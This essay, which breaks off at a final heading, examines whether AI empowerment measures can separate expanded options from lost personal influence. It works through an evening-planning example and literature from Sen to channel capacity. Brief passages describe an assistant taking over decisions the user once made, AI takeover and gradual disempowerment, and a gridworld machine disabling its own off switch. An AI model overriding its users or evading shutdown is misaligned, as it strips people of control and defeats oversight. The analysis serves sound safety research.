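# Distinguishing expanded options from reduced personal influence in measures of AI empowerment

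## How can a person gain options and lose influence at the same time?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence use "empowerment" to mean a number that measures how much a person, an animal or a machine can bring about in its surroundings. Several of them want AI systems to raise that number for the people they serve. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a system that steers towards situations in which people could attain many different goals, without knowing or guessing what a person currently wants. But an assistant can make new things possible for a person while also taking over decisions that the person used to make, and a single number may hide one of these effects.

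A woman is planning an evening at either a café or a garden, with jazz, folk, techno or a string quartet, so there are eight possible evenings. On her own, she can choose the venue but not the music, because both venues play only jazz. If she has an AI assistant, it can book either venue and arrange any of the four kinds of music.

An obedient assistant lets her choose the venue and the music, and delivers what she chooses. A takeover assistant lets her choose the music but books the venue by a rule she can neither predict nor affect, such as taking whichever place answers the phone first. From her point of view, the venue might as well be decided by a coin toss. An ignoring assistant settles both the venue and the music this way, and each of the eight evenings is equally likely whatever she says.

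| Situation | Venue | Music | Evenings that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | She picks | Always jazz | The two with jazz |
| Obedient assistant | She picks | She picks | All eight |
| Takeover assistant | Random from her point of view | She picks | All eight |
| Ignoring assistant | Random from her point of view | Random from her point of view | All eight |

With the takeover assistant, she can have a string quartet, which she could never have had alone, but she can no longer decide where to hear it.

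### States, options and influence

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in whatever detail matters, such as "nothing is booked yet" or "the garden is booked and techno is playing". An action is something a party can do in a given state, such as naming a venue (her action) or booking one (the assistant's). The next state depends on the present state, everybody's actions, and sometimes chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. The obedient policy works only if the state includes what she has asked for. All three assistants have the same actions available and differ only in policy, so whatever she loses when the ignoring assistant replaces the obedient one is due to the change in policy.

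An option is an outcome that can come about from the present situation with the person taking part, whoever brings it about. This is broader than the everyday sense, because a techno evening in the garden is an option under the ignoring assistant even though she can do nothing to get it. The definition also includes outcomes she would never choose (she may loathe techno), and economists have long disputed whether those should count. *Freedom of Choice*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), describes the standard consumer theory, in which a shopper is no worse off if she loses every alternative to what she would have bought anyway. Sen replies that the loss may or may not harm her interests, but that the extent of her freedom should be assessed separately and can shrink even when her purchase stays the same. The techno evenings therefore belong in an account of what is possible,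 and their value to her is a separate question.

Personal influence is the degree to which the outcome depends on what the person does. We can test for it by changing her action while holding everything else fixed. If she had named the café instead of the garden, the evening would have gone differently with the obedient assistant, but nothing she said to the ignoring assistant would change the probability of any outcome. Options and influence can move in opposite directions because an outcome counts as an option no matter who brings it about, while influence depends only on how much her own actions affect the outcome.

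The outcome also has separate aspects, which an assistant may treat differently. The prior domain is the aspects the person could already affect without the assistant, in this example the venue. The added domain is the aspects that can vary only because the assistant is there, in this example the music. Music stays in the added domain even when the ignoring assistant chooses it, because it still varies, though never at her instruction. Gains and losses also need a baseline, or comparison condition, which for now is the evening she would plan alone. Compared with that baseline, the takeover assistant gives her influence over the added domain and removes her influence over the prior domain. The ignoring assistant leaves her with no influence over either.

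### Uncertainty in bits

Influence comes in degrees, and several of the formulas express the degree in bits, a unit from information theory. They rest on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. For n equally likely results the entropy is log₂ n, the power to which one must raise 2 to get n, so a choice among four has 2 bits and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Where the results are not equally likely, the general formula weights each one by its probability:

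H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The entropies of independent variables add up. A fair coin and a fair die thrown together have twelve equally likely results and an entropy of about 3.58 bits, which is the coin's 1 bit plus the die's 2.58.

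Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for somebody who knows X. If one person tosses a coin and another throws a die, knowing how the coin landed doesn't help predict the die, so the mutual information is zero. Suppose instead that a croupier looks at the coin, then keeps throwing the die until it shows an even number after heads or an odd number after tails. For a bystander who hasn't seen the coin, all six faces are still equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Once he sees the coin, only three faces are possible, and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. If the croupier misreads the coin one time in ten, it drops to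 about 0.53 bits.

Mutual information has two properties that matter for measuring influence. It is symmetric, meaning that the die reveals as much about the coin as the coin does about the die, so the figure alone does not show which one affects the other. It also depends on how people use the coin. If someone stops tossing the coin and always lays it heads up, the die shows only even numbers. Everybody already knows how the coin lies, so looking at it removes no uncertainty about the die. The mutual information is then zero, even though the croupier follows the same rule as before and a coin laid tails up would still change the die. Channel capacity, the first quantity to be called empowerment in this field, is the largest mutual information over all ways of using the coin. When these measures are applied to a person, her actions take the place of the coin and the later state of the world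 takes the place of the die.

### Control, and getting what one would have chosen

Earlier writing on liberty draws a similar distinction. Sen discussed it in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and kept returning to it. In his published Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) describes two aspects of liberty. The opportunity aspect is that liberty can help people achieve what they would choose to achieve in their private domains. The process aspect is that it can leave them directly in charge of those choices, whatever they achieve. Sen thinks an account of liberty confined to either aspect is inadequate.

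In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who decides, on reflection, that she would like to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society keep her indoors, she loses both the opportunity to go out and control over the decision. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but she still loses control over the decision. To show the opportunity aspect, Sen compares being forced to go out with being forced to stay in and polish other people's shoes. Both are orders, so they differ mainly in the opportunity they give her. Sen grants that the two aspects are not perfectly separate, since a plausible account of a person's opportunities might include having alternatives.

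Sen also resists the conclusion that control is what really counts, which Natasha's case might suggest. Fröhlich (2013), in *Reflexões sobre a liberdade*, retells a case from Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures in which a patient is unconscious in hospital and somebody else has to choose between two treatments. One promises a faster recovery, but its developers tested it on live animals, which the patient opposes on ethical grounds. The person responsible picks the slower treatment. The patient has controlled nothing, yet for Sen this choice respects the patient's freedom because it follows what the patient would have chosen. Sen distinguishes freedom as control from freedom as power. Similarly, police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of a pedestrian who does not want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control.

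About half the time, the takeover assistant will book the venue the woman would have picked, but only by luck. G. A. Cohen accused Sen of counting such accidents as freedom. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) supplies a condition that would rule them out, though it does not try to defend Sen against the charge. A person must get what she prefers because she prefers it, and the outcome must change if her preference does. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like the cell. By this test, the takeover assistant gives the woman no freedom over the venue, even when it books the right one.

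An assistant might learn from a user's earlier evenings out that she likes the garden in June and the café when it rains, and book accordingly. She has what Sen calls indirect liberty over the venue, because the bookings would have been different if her tastes had been. She has no personal influence on the evening itself, since nothing she does that day changes the booking, but she has some over a span of months because her past choices shaped the assistant's rule. Any measure of influence therefore has to specify which of her actions count and over what period. Pettit adds the condition that the result should not depend on someone else's goodwill, and even an obedient assistant may not meet it.

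Sen's process aspect is close to personal influence, but his opportunity aspect is narrower than a list of options, because an option counts as an opportunity in his sense only if it depends on what the person would choose. The assistant that ignores her makes six more evenings possible, so it adds options without giving her any new opportunity.

A similar distinction appears in the literature on AI risk, on a far larger scale. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates "power-to", a person's capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On these definitions, people could in principle keep the power to feed themselves, make friends and build good lives after losing their influence over where society was going. They could lose that influence because AI systems seized power, which is what "takeover" means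 in the title, or because people slowly handed over decisions, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### Why one number may mislead

Sen gives an example of the problem with relying on one measure. Given the same care, women tend to live longer than men, so a planner who considered only equality in the capability to live long would have an argument for giving men more medical attention than women with the same illness. Sen takes this to be clearly unfair to the women, and holds that fairness in the process can override the equal result. The longevity figures might be accurate, but acting on them alone would lead to this unfairness.

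A designer who tunes an assistant to a single empowerment score runs the same risk. Suppose the score rises with each kind of music the assistant adds and falls when the woman loses the choice of venue. If there is no cap on what music can contribute, enough extra music will outweigh that loss, however heavily the venue is weighted. The designer will then prefer the takeover assistant to no assistant. This would hardly matter if the obedient assistant were available without drawbacks, since it supplies the same music and leaves the venue to her. But often asking takes time, or the quartet will play only where the assistant can find a free room. The choice may then be between the takeover assistant and none, and a designer who follows the score will choose takeover on the woman's behalf.

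Heitzig and Potham give their system an objective that permits this kind of exchange. The system "softly" maximises one long-run total of human power, meaning that it favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. Their axioms limit trade-offs between people, because some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another, equally powerful person. They set no such limit on trade-offs among one person's goals. Their neutrality axiom requires the measure of a person's power to depend only on how attainable her various goals are, not on what they are. This makes sense because a system that isn't allowed to guess what she wants has no basis for ranking her goals. But if a goal about the venue becomes unattainable and a goal about the music becomes as attainable as the first had been, the measure can stay the same and so fail to record the exchange.

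The exchange may well be a good one, and many people would gladly give up choosing the venue in return for a free choice of music. But that is for the person to judge, and she can do so only if she can see the gain and the loss separately. Sen objects on similar grounds to using income as the standard for how well off someone is, because doing so hides a value judgement in a "valuationally opaque" convention.

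To show her the gain and the loss separately, someone would need a measure, or a pair of measures, that gives one figure for what she gained in the added domain and another for what she lost in the prior domain. Whether existing measures can do this depends on what each one counts when applied to the four evenings. Outside a toy example, separating the two effects also depends on how much of either a researcher could establish from a real assistant's usage logs, which contain what a person typed and what happened next, but not what would have happened if she had typed something else.

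## What do counts of reachable states leave out?

The simplest way to measure what is possible for the woman planning her evening is to count the evenings that could occur. The reachable set is the set of states that can occur within a given number of steps, and its size is the reachable-state count. To keep the example short, we count only the final states, in which the venue and the music are both settled. The count is 2 when she plans alone and 8 with any of the three assistants.

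The count rises by the same amount whether the assistant obeys her, takes over the venue or ignores her. A state is included if some combination of her actions, the assistant's actions and chance gives it a probability above zero, regardless of whose action selects among the states. Taking logarithms turns the counts of 2 and 8 into 1 bit and 3 bits, but the three assistants still score the same.

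### Why three axioms lead to counting

Economists arrived at counting by a different route. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) studied opportunity sets, the sets of alternatives from which a person can choose one, and asked how to rank them by the freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms that such a ranking should satisfy:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
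- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option on its own.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets purely by the number of options in them.

The proof swaps options one at a time. For example, it can show that {café jazz, garden jazz} and {café folk, garden techno} offer equal freedom. By the indifference axiom, café jazz alone offers as much freedom as café folk alone. By independence, the two remain equal when garden jazz is added to both, so replacing café jazz with café folk in the first set doesn't change how much freedom it offers. By the same argument, neither does replacing garden jazz with garden techno, which turns the first set into the second. Such swaps can turn any set into any other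 of the same size, so all sets of equal size offer equal freedom. For sets of unequal size, the proof starts from strict monotonicity, by which {café jazz, garden jazz} offers more freedom than {café jazz}. Adding the same options to both sets preserves this ranking, so one extra option always means more freedom.

The axioms don't specify who chooses, because an opportunity set is defined as one from which the person can have whichever member she picks. The woman has such a set when she is alone or has the obedient assistant, but not when she has the assistant that ignores her. Applying the theorem to her reachable set in that last case drops the assumption that made the axioms plausible. She has no more choice among those eight evenings than she would have with one, so by the reasoning behind the indifference axiom, she would rank equal with someone who has a single option. Strict monotonicity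 also loses its appeal if a coin toss decides between the two options.

Bervoets (2006) similarly argues in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* that if two entries in a person's opportunity set differ only in what the neighbours do, listing both treats the neighbours' decision as the person's own. He imagines a man who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. The man can still walk there, but he may stop for fear of being shot. Instead of counting options, Bervoets considers ranking situations either by the best outcome a person could get or by the best outcome the person can guarantee whatever others do.

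Suppose the woman cares mainly about the music, likes the quartet best, then folk, jazz and techno, and prefers the garden to the café. With any of the three assistants, the best evening she could get is the quartet in the garden, so the first criterion rates them equally. The second criterion separates them, because the best she can guarantee is the quartet in the garden with the obedient assistant, the quartet at the café with the takeover assistant, and techno at the café with the ignoring one. Alone, she can guarantee jazz in the garden. But using the second criterion requires knowing her preferences, and its ranking of the takeover assistant above no assistant does not reflect that she no longer picks the venue.

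The usual objection to counting is that near-identical options count in full. Pattanaik and Xu raised this objection themselves and called their rule naive. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) repeats their example, in which a person who can travel by blue car or red car has exactly as much freedom as one who can travel by train or red car. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting groups of similar options instead, but this treats similarity as all or nothing, so a blue train and a red bus count for as much as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees tried several ways of including degrees of difference, but each led to contradictions with suitably weakened axioms.

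Counts of reachable states have the same problem. If the description of the evening also records which of ten identical chairs the woman sits on, every count in the example rises tenfold. Whoever writes the state description can make almost any aspect dominate the count.

### Measures of what the machine can reach

One early use of reachability in AI safety was to stop a machine from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the machine's reward whenever its actions put states out of reach:

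penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In this formula s is the present state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the machine had done nothing on its last step. R(s; x) measures how readily the machine could get from s to x under the best policy for getting there, and the sum runs over all states x. Because R measures what the machine can reach, not what the woman can, the penalty for booking the garden is the same whether she asked for it or a coin decided it. Unlike in a plain count, a newly reachable state cannot cancel a lost one, because the "max" sets every gain to zero. Krakovna and colleagues point out that gains can offset losses in empowerment. If a machine replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the change. They also concede that calculating the formula exactly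 is feasible only in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares, because the calculation covers every pair of states.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses arbitrary goals in place of states. As Krakovna and colleagues present it, the penalty is the average, over a set of such goals, of |V(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the most reward the machine could collect by pursuing the goal from that state. V also measures the machine's ability, and the absolute value means that gains are penalised as well as losses. An assistant that became able to book string quartets would incur a penalty even if the woman had asked for a quartet. Penalising gains can be useful. In a gridworld where the machine could disable its own off switch, and the baseline was a machine that never acted, the machine disabled the switch under versions of both measures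 that penalised only losses, but not under versions that penalised every change. But if an assistant keeps the same abilities and stops listening to the woman, she loses influence and the penalty is zero.

POWER, also from Turner and colleagues, is an average over many possible goals. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes it as the average difference between what an optimal agent could collect from a state and the reward in that state. Turner and colleagues used it to study why AI systems might seek power, so it again measured the reach of the agent doing the optimising. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals favour actions that keep more states available. POWER does better than a count if one computes it for the woman instead and treats the assistant's policy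 as part of her surroundings. If each of the eight evenings has an independent random value between 0 and 1, the unplanned present has a value of zero, and she chooses as well as she can, she averages 0.67 alone, 0.89 with the obedient assistant, 0.71 with the takeover assistant and 0.50 with the ignoring one. She now scores lower with the ignoring assistant than she does alone. But she scores higher with the takeover assistant than alone, because on average the extra music is worth more than the lost choice of venue, and her score doesn't show that loss.

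### Measures of what another agent can reach

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that helps people without guessing their goals. The name stands for Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c · E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it matters. Du and colleagues define empowerment as channel capacity, but computing that would have been too slow for an assistant that learns while a person uses it. They used the diversity of final states instead.

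In a gridworld, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct states in which the person and some heavy blocks ended up. They also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Positions there are continuous, so counting distinct ones is meaningless. From each state, their program instead simulated ten runs with random actions and computed the variance of the lander's final positions. It multiplied the variance by c = 0.001 and added the result to the reward of a "copilot" that shared the controls with the player.

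Neither calculation shows whose actions caused the spread. In the gridworld, only the assistant could move the blocks, but the count included their positions. In the game, the player and the copilot fly the same lander. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the substitute mixes both parties' empowerment, and suggest that this is why AvE's results were erratic in their own tests. Unlike a count, variance can also be higher when fewer positions are reachable. Two equally likely positions, 0 and 10, have a variance of 25, while eleven equally likely positions from 0 to 10 have a variance of 10.

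The method helped both real and simulated people succeed. When four blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of the grid, an assistant using the method freed the person to reach the goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to infer the goal succeeded in half the trials when it treated every square as a candidate. When it had only two candidates, one of them correct, it succeeded in every trial and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps against 4.8 for the first assistant.

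Du and colleagues then had twenty people play 50 rounds of Lunar Lander with each of two copilots, which were similar except that only one was trained with the diversity bonus. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot trained with the bonus steadied the lander but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters. That looks like a small case of gaining options while losing influence, and most players made good use of it. The study compared the two copilots only with each other, so it can't show how much influence players lost compared with flying alone. When the researchers set c too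 high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept many final positions possible and prevented a landing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues dropped channel capacity and trained a helper to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader. They define choice in three ways. The leader follows a policy π from the present state s, and S is its state n steps later.

Discrete choice = number of values S can take

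Entropic choice = H(S | s)

Immediate choice = H(π(a | s))

Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach under its policy. Entropic choice is never larger than the logarithm of that number, and it gives less weight to improbable states. Immediate choice covers only the next step and is based on the assumption that different actions always lead to different states, so the entropy of the leader's actions equals the entropy of its next state.

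The world also includes the helper, so raw entropy would reward a helper for behaving erratically. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore define another version of entropic choice that takes the helper's actions as known and measures only the remaining uncertainty. The table applies all of these measures to the woman's evening, assuming that she picks at random among the evenings she could ask for and that the final state records only the evening itself.

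| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Entropic choice, assistant's actions known | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

None of the columns separates the three assistants. Immediate choice fails because the woman can make eight different requests of an assistant that ignores them all, which breaks the assumption that different actions lead to different states. The corrected version of entropic choice was meant to remove variation that the assistant introduces, but it also removes the woman's influence. This happens because the obedient assistant carries out her wishes by making the bookings itself, and those bookings fully determine the evening.

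If she has settled tastes, entropic choice can even favour the assistant that ignores her. Suppose she asks for the quartet in the garden 93 per cent of the time and for each of the other seven evenings 1 per cent of the time. With the obedient assistant, her evenings become predictable and entropic choice falls to about 0.56 bits. With the ignoring one, it is still 3 bits.

These failures did not arise in the experiments, where the leader and helper each moved their own piece. In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a foraging game that required two agents to pick each apple, a helper trained only on the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. With a cooperative partner, the leader averaged 55.3 per cent of its maximum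 immediate choice and 94.3 per cent of its maximum reward. With a partner that acted randomly, the figures were 19.1 and 4.0 per cent. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on its reward, perhaps because choice gave them feedback at every step rather than only when a pursuer caught the leader.

So choice can be a good guide to success in worlds of this kind, but it failed in one gridworld. The leader was trying to get an apple in a dead-end corridor, where few moves are possible. A helper with a short horizon and a high weight on the future stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, which preserved the leader's measured choice but denied it the apple.

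Later researchers have used other measures. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) object that reachability measures do not change if an assistant weakens the effect of someone's actions without closing off any state. They use mutual information instead. Heitzig and Potham base their measure of individual power on the goals a person could attain.

### What can be said for counting

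Counts of reachable states are easy to estimate. Franzmeyer and colleagues can estimate entropic choice from observed state transitions, without a model of what the other agent's actions would do. To compute that agent's empowerment, they would need a list of its possible actions, a simulator to try them in, and a search over all the ways it might choose among them.

A plain count still gives an upper bound on influence. The mutual information between the woman's actions and the outcome cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the count. If an assistant leaves only two evenings possible, she has at most 1 bit of influence. Because this is only an upper bound, she may have no influence even when the count is high.

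A restricted count does measure influence. Hold the assistant's policy fixed and count only the states that the woman's own actions select. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of this number is exactly the channel capacity. Deterministic here means that the starting state and her actions together settle the final state, so the assistant tosses no coins. Let N be the number of different final states that her possible action sequences lead to. The mutual information between her actions A and the final state S is

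I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Since A determines S, the last term is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), which is at most log₂ N for N possible states. She reaches that maximum if she picks one action sequence for each final state and chooses among them with equal probability. The channel capacity is therefore log₂ N. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) obtain the same result for their deterministic examples, except that they count whole trajectories and not just end states.

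For the woman alone, N is 2 and the capacity is 1 bit. With the obedient assistant, N is 8 and the capacity is 3 bits. The other two assistants become deterministic if they follow fixed rules instead of tossing coins. If the ignoring assistant always books techno at the café, N is 1 and her capacity is 0 bits. If the takeover assistant always books the café but plays whatever music she asks for, N is 4 and her capacity is 2 bits. An ordinary reachable-state count would now give the same four values of N, because her actions are the only remaining source of variation. It went wrong in the original example because it also counted variation from the assistants' coin tosses.

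The restriction removes much of the appeal of counting, because observing which states occur is no longer enough. To find out which states the woman's actions select, a researcher also has to know what would have happened if she had acted differently. The restricted count is also still a single number, so a gain in one kind of choice can hide the loss of another. With the deterministic takeover assistant, she goes from choosing between two venues with one kind of music to choosing among four kinds of music at one venue. Her count doubles from 2 to 4, although she has lost the only choice she had before.

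## Does channel capacity tell options and influence apart?

The restricted count, which includes only the states that a person's own actions select, is a special case of an older measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a quantity that any organism could usefully increase when it has no particular task. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all let their owner do more things. Counting an agent's available actions would not capture this, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. So they measured how much information an agent could pass from its actions to what it later observes:

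empowerment = max I(A;S), over all ways p(a) of choosing the actions

A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel, such as a noisy telephone line. Here the channel is the world, through which the agent's actions affect what it senses. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives two simple cases. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment.

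Because of the maximisation, capacity measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. If the woman planning her evening alone has picked the garden every week for ten years, she still has 1 bit of capacity, because she could have picked the café. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a way to score a situation, not a prediction of how anyone will behave.

The definition also requires her actions to cause the outcome. Suppose an assistant suggests a venue each week, she repeats the suggestion as her request, and the assistant books it. Her requests match the bookings perfectly, but they would match even if the assistant ignored them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that one has to intervene on the actions, setting them independently of everything else, and see how the outcome responds.

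Finally, the result depends on what S records. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if S records the feeling in the hands, but not if S records only which page is showing. They count only what the agent can perceive, so a neuron that a person unknowingly causes to fire doesn't count, even if a neurosurgeon could detect it. For the evening, S will be the venue and the music, both of which the woman will notice.

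### The assistant as part of her surroundings

Capacity treats everything except the person's own choice as part of the channel, and that includes the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this step out:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the person's action, b is the assistant's, π is the assistant's policy, and the sum runs over everything the assistant might do. The left side gives the probability of each next state when the person does a and the assistant follows its policy. Changing the policy therefore changes the person's capacity, even if both parties' available actions stay the same. For the same reason, the obedient assistant's user has her capacity only as long as the assistant keeps obeying.

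In a simulation from Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), a second disc's unpredictable movement reduced a disc's empowerment more than the collision between them did. The first disc moved across a flat surface towards the second, choosing one of five turns at each of four steps. The researchers ran all 625 sequences of turns ten times each and estimated how well the first disc controlled its final position and speed. Where it might or might not hit the second disc, its empowerment fell substantially if the second disc turned at random, much less if the second disc moved predictably in a straight line, and only slightly if the second disc was fixed in place.

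Knowing what another party will do can therefore give a person influence. Imagine an assistant that tosses a coin each week and, on heads, books the café when she asks for the garden and the garden when she asks for the café. If she can't see the coin, either request is equally likely to lead to either venue, so she has no capacity over the venue. If the assistant tells her the result before she asks, she can request the venue she doesn't want whenever the coin lands heads, and she has the full bit. Salge and colleagues' introduction shows that, in general, an agent that doesn't know the state of its surroundings can never have more capacity than the average for an agent that does.

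The same introduction distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which may be based on false beliefs about the world. If the woman believes that the assistant that ignores her is listening, she will estimate her empowerment at 3 bits when it is actually zero.

### Subtracting what her request leaves open

For the woman's evening, the formula I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) takes the variety of outcomes and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after her request. If she chooses with equal probability among the requests open to her, the variety equals her entropic choice, which is 1 bit without an assistant and 3 bits with any of the three original assistants. The assistants differ in how much uncertainty remains. With the obedient assistant, none does. With the takeover assistant, 1 bit remains, because if she asks for a string quartet, the quartet may play in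 either venue. With the ignoring assistant, all 3 bits remain.

| Situation | Variety, H(S) | Left open by her request, H(S\|A) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Takeover assistant that always books the café | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

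These figures are the maxima, so they are her channel capacities. The figures for the woman alone, the obedient assistant and the café-only assistant match the logarithms of the restricted counts. With the takeover assistant that tosses coins, she affects only the music, which has at most 2 bits of variety. With the assistant that ignores her, the figure is zero however she chooses.

Capacity passes the test that the reachable-state count failed. It rates the ignoring assistant below no assistant, and it puts the three original assistants in the right order. But the last row shows that it can't distinguish a takeover assistant that tosses a coin for the venue from one that always books the café, since both leave her with 2 bits. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge and colleagues explain that capacity can be low either because the agent can reach few states (lack of reachability)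 or because noise interferes with the effect of its actions (lack of controllability). With the coin-tossing assistant, all eight evenings are still possible, but chance decides the venue. The café-only assistant removes half the evenings and lets her choose among the rest. The two middle columns distinguish these cases, but the distinction is lost when one is subtracted from the other to get capacity. Anyone who has computed capacity this way already has both terms and could publish them.

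### Splitting the total by domain

Capacity also shares a larger problem with the restricted count. When the woman gets the takeover assistant, her total rises from 1 bit to 2, which hides the loss of the venue.

One can divide the total with the chain rule, a standard identity in information theory. None of the empowerment papers named so far uses it to separate a prior domain from an added one, so the split that follows is a new derivation and not a published result. Let V be the venue and M the music. The entropy of the pair is the entropy of the venue plus the entropy of the music for someone who knows the venue:

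H(V,M) = H(V) + H(M|V)

The same holds once her action is known, H(V,M|A) = H(V|A) + H(M|V,A). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

I(A;V,M) = I(A;V) + I(A;M|V)

The first term on the right is the information her request gives about the venue. The second is the information it adds about the music for someone who already knows the venue.

| Situation | Venue (prior domain) | Music (added domain) | Total |
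|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The takeover assistant reduces her influence over the venue by 1 bit and increases her influence over the music by 2 bits, for a total change of +1 bit. The obedient assistant leaves her influence over the venue unchanged and increases her influence over the music by 2 bits. The ignoring assistant reduces her influence over the venue by 1 bit and leaves her influence over the music unchanged. If she had originally been able to choose among four venues instead of two, the takeover assistant would have removed 2 bits and added 2, and her capacity would not have changed.

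The split is only as good as the description of the domains. Suppose she used to pick the café for a lively evening and the garden for a quiet one. An analyst who calls the prior domain "mood" could say she still controls it with the takeover assistant, because she can ask for techno or a quartet. That may be the better description if mood was all she cared about. But the analyst has to fix the description before measuring anything, because choosing between "venue" and "mood" after seeing the results would let the analyst decide whether the measure shows a loss.

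The order of the terms can also matter. Suppose an assistant offers her two packages, jazz at the café or a quartet in the garden. Her one choice settles both venue and music, so anyone who knows the venue also knows the music. The chain rule assigns 1 bit to the venue and none to the music if the venue comes first, and the reverse if the music does. Putting the prior domain first is a convention that assigns it any information the two domains share. This makes a loss in the prior domain harder to see if the new aspects of the outcome vary with the old ones.

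The chain rule applies to one way of acting at a time, and the way of acting that maximises the total need not maximise each part. Consider an assistant that takes only one instruction per evening. She can name a venue, in which case it picks the music at random, or name the music, in which case it picks the venue at random. If she always names a venue, she has 1 bit of influence over the venue, and if she always names the music, she has 2 bits over the music. Her total capacity is 2 bits, not 3, and she reaches it by always naming the music. That leaves only two possible evenings, or 1 bit of uncertainty, while naming a venue leaves four, or 2 bits. Splitting the total under that behaviour gives 0 bits for the venue, the same as with the takeover assistant, although here she could have had the garden by asking for it.

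Computing a separate capacity for the venue distinguishes the two assistants. The original definition allows this, since Klyubin and colleagues note that any function of what happens after the actions can replace the sensor reading. Her capacity over the venue alone is 1 bit with the assistant that takes one instruction and 0 bits with the takeover assistant. The separate capacities no longer have to add up to the total, but that hardly matters for judging whether she has lost something she used to control.

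An experiment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows how much measured empowerment depends on which variables are included. An agent on an open grid can reach 61 squares in five moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, and let its sensor register the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. When the sensor registered only the agent's own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. They describe the box as "an extra reservoir for empowerment". An AI assistant can similarly raise a person's measured empowerment by giving them control over more variables, including some that nobody cares about.

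### Influence that people exercise

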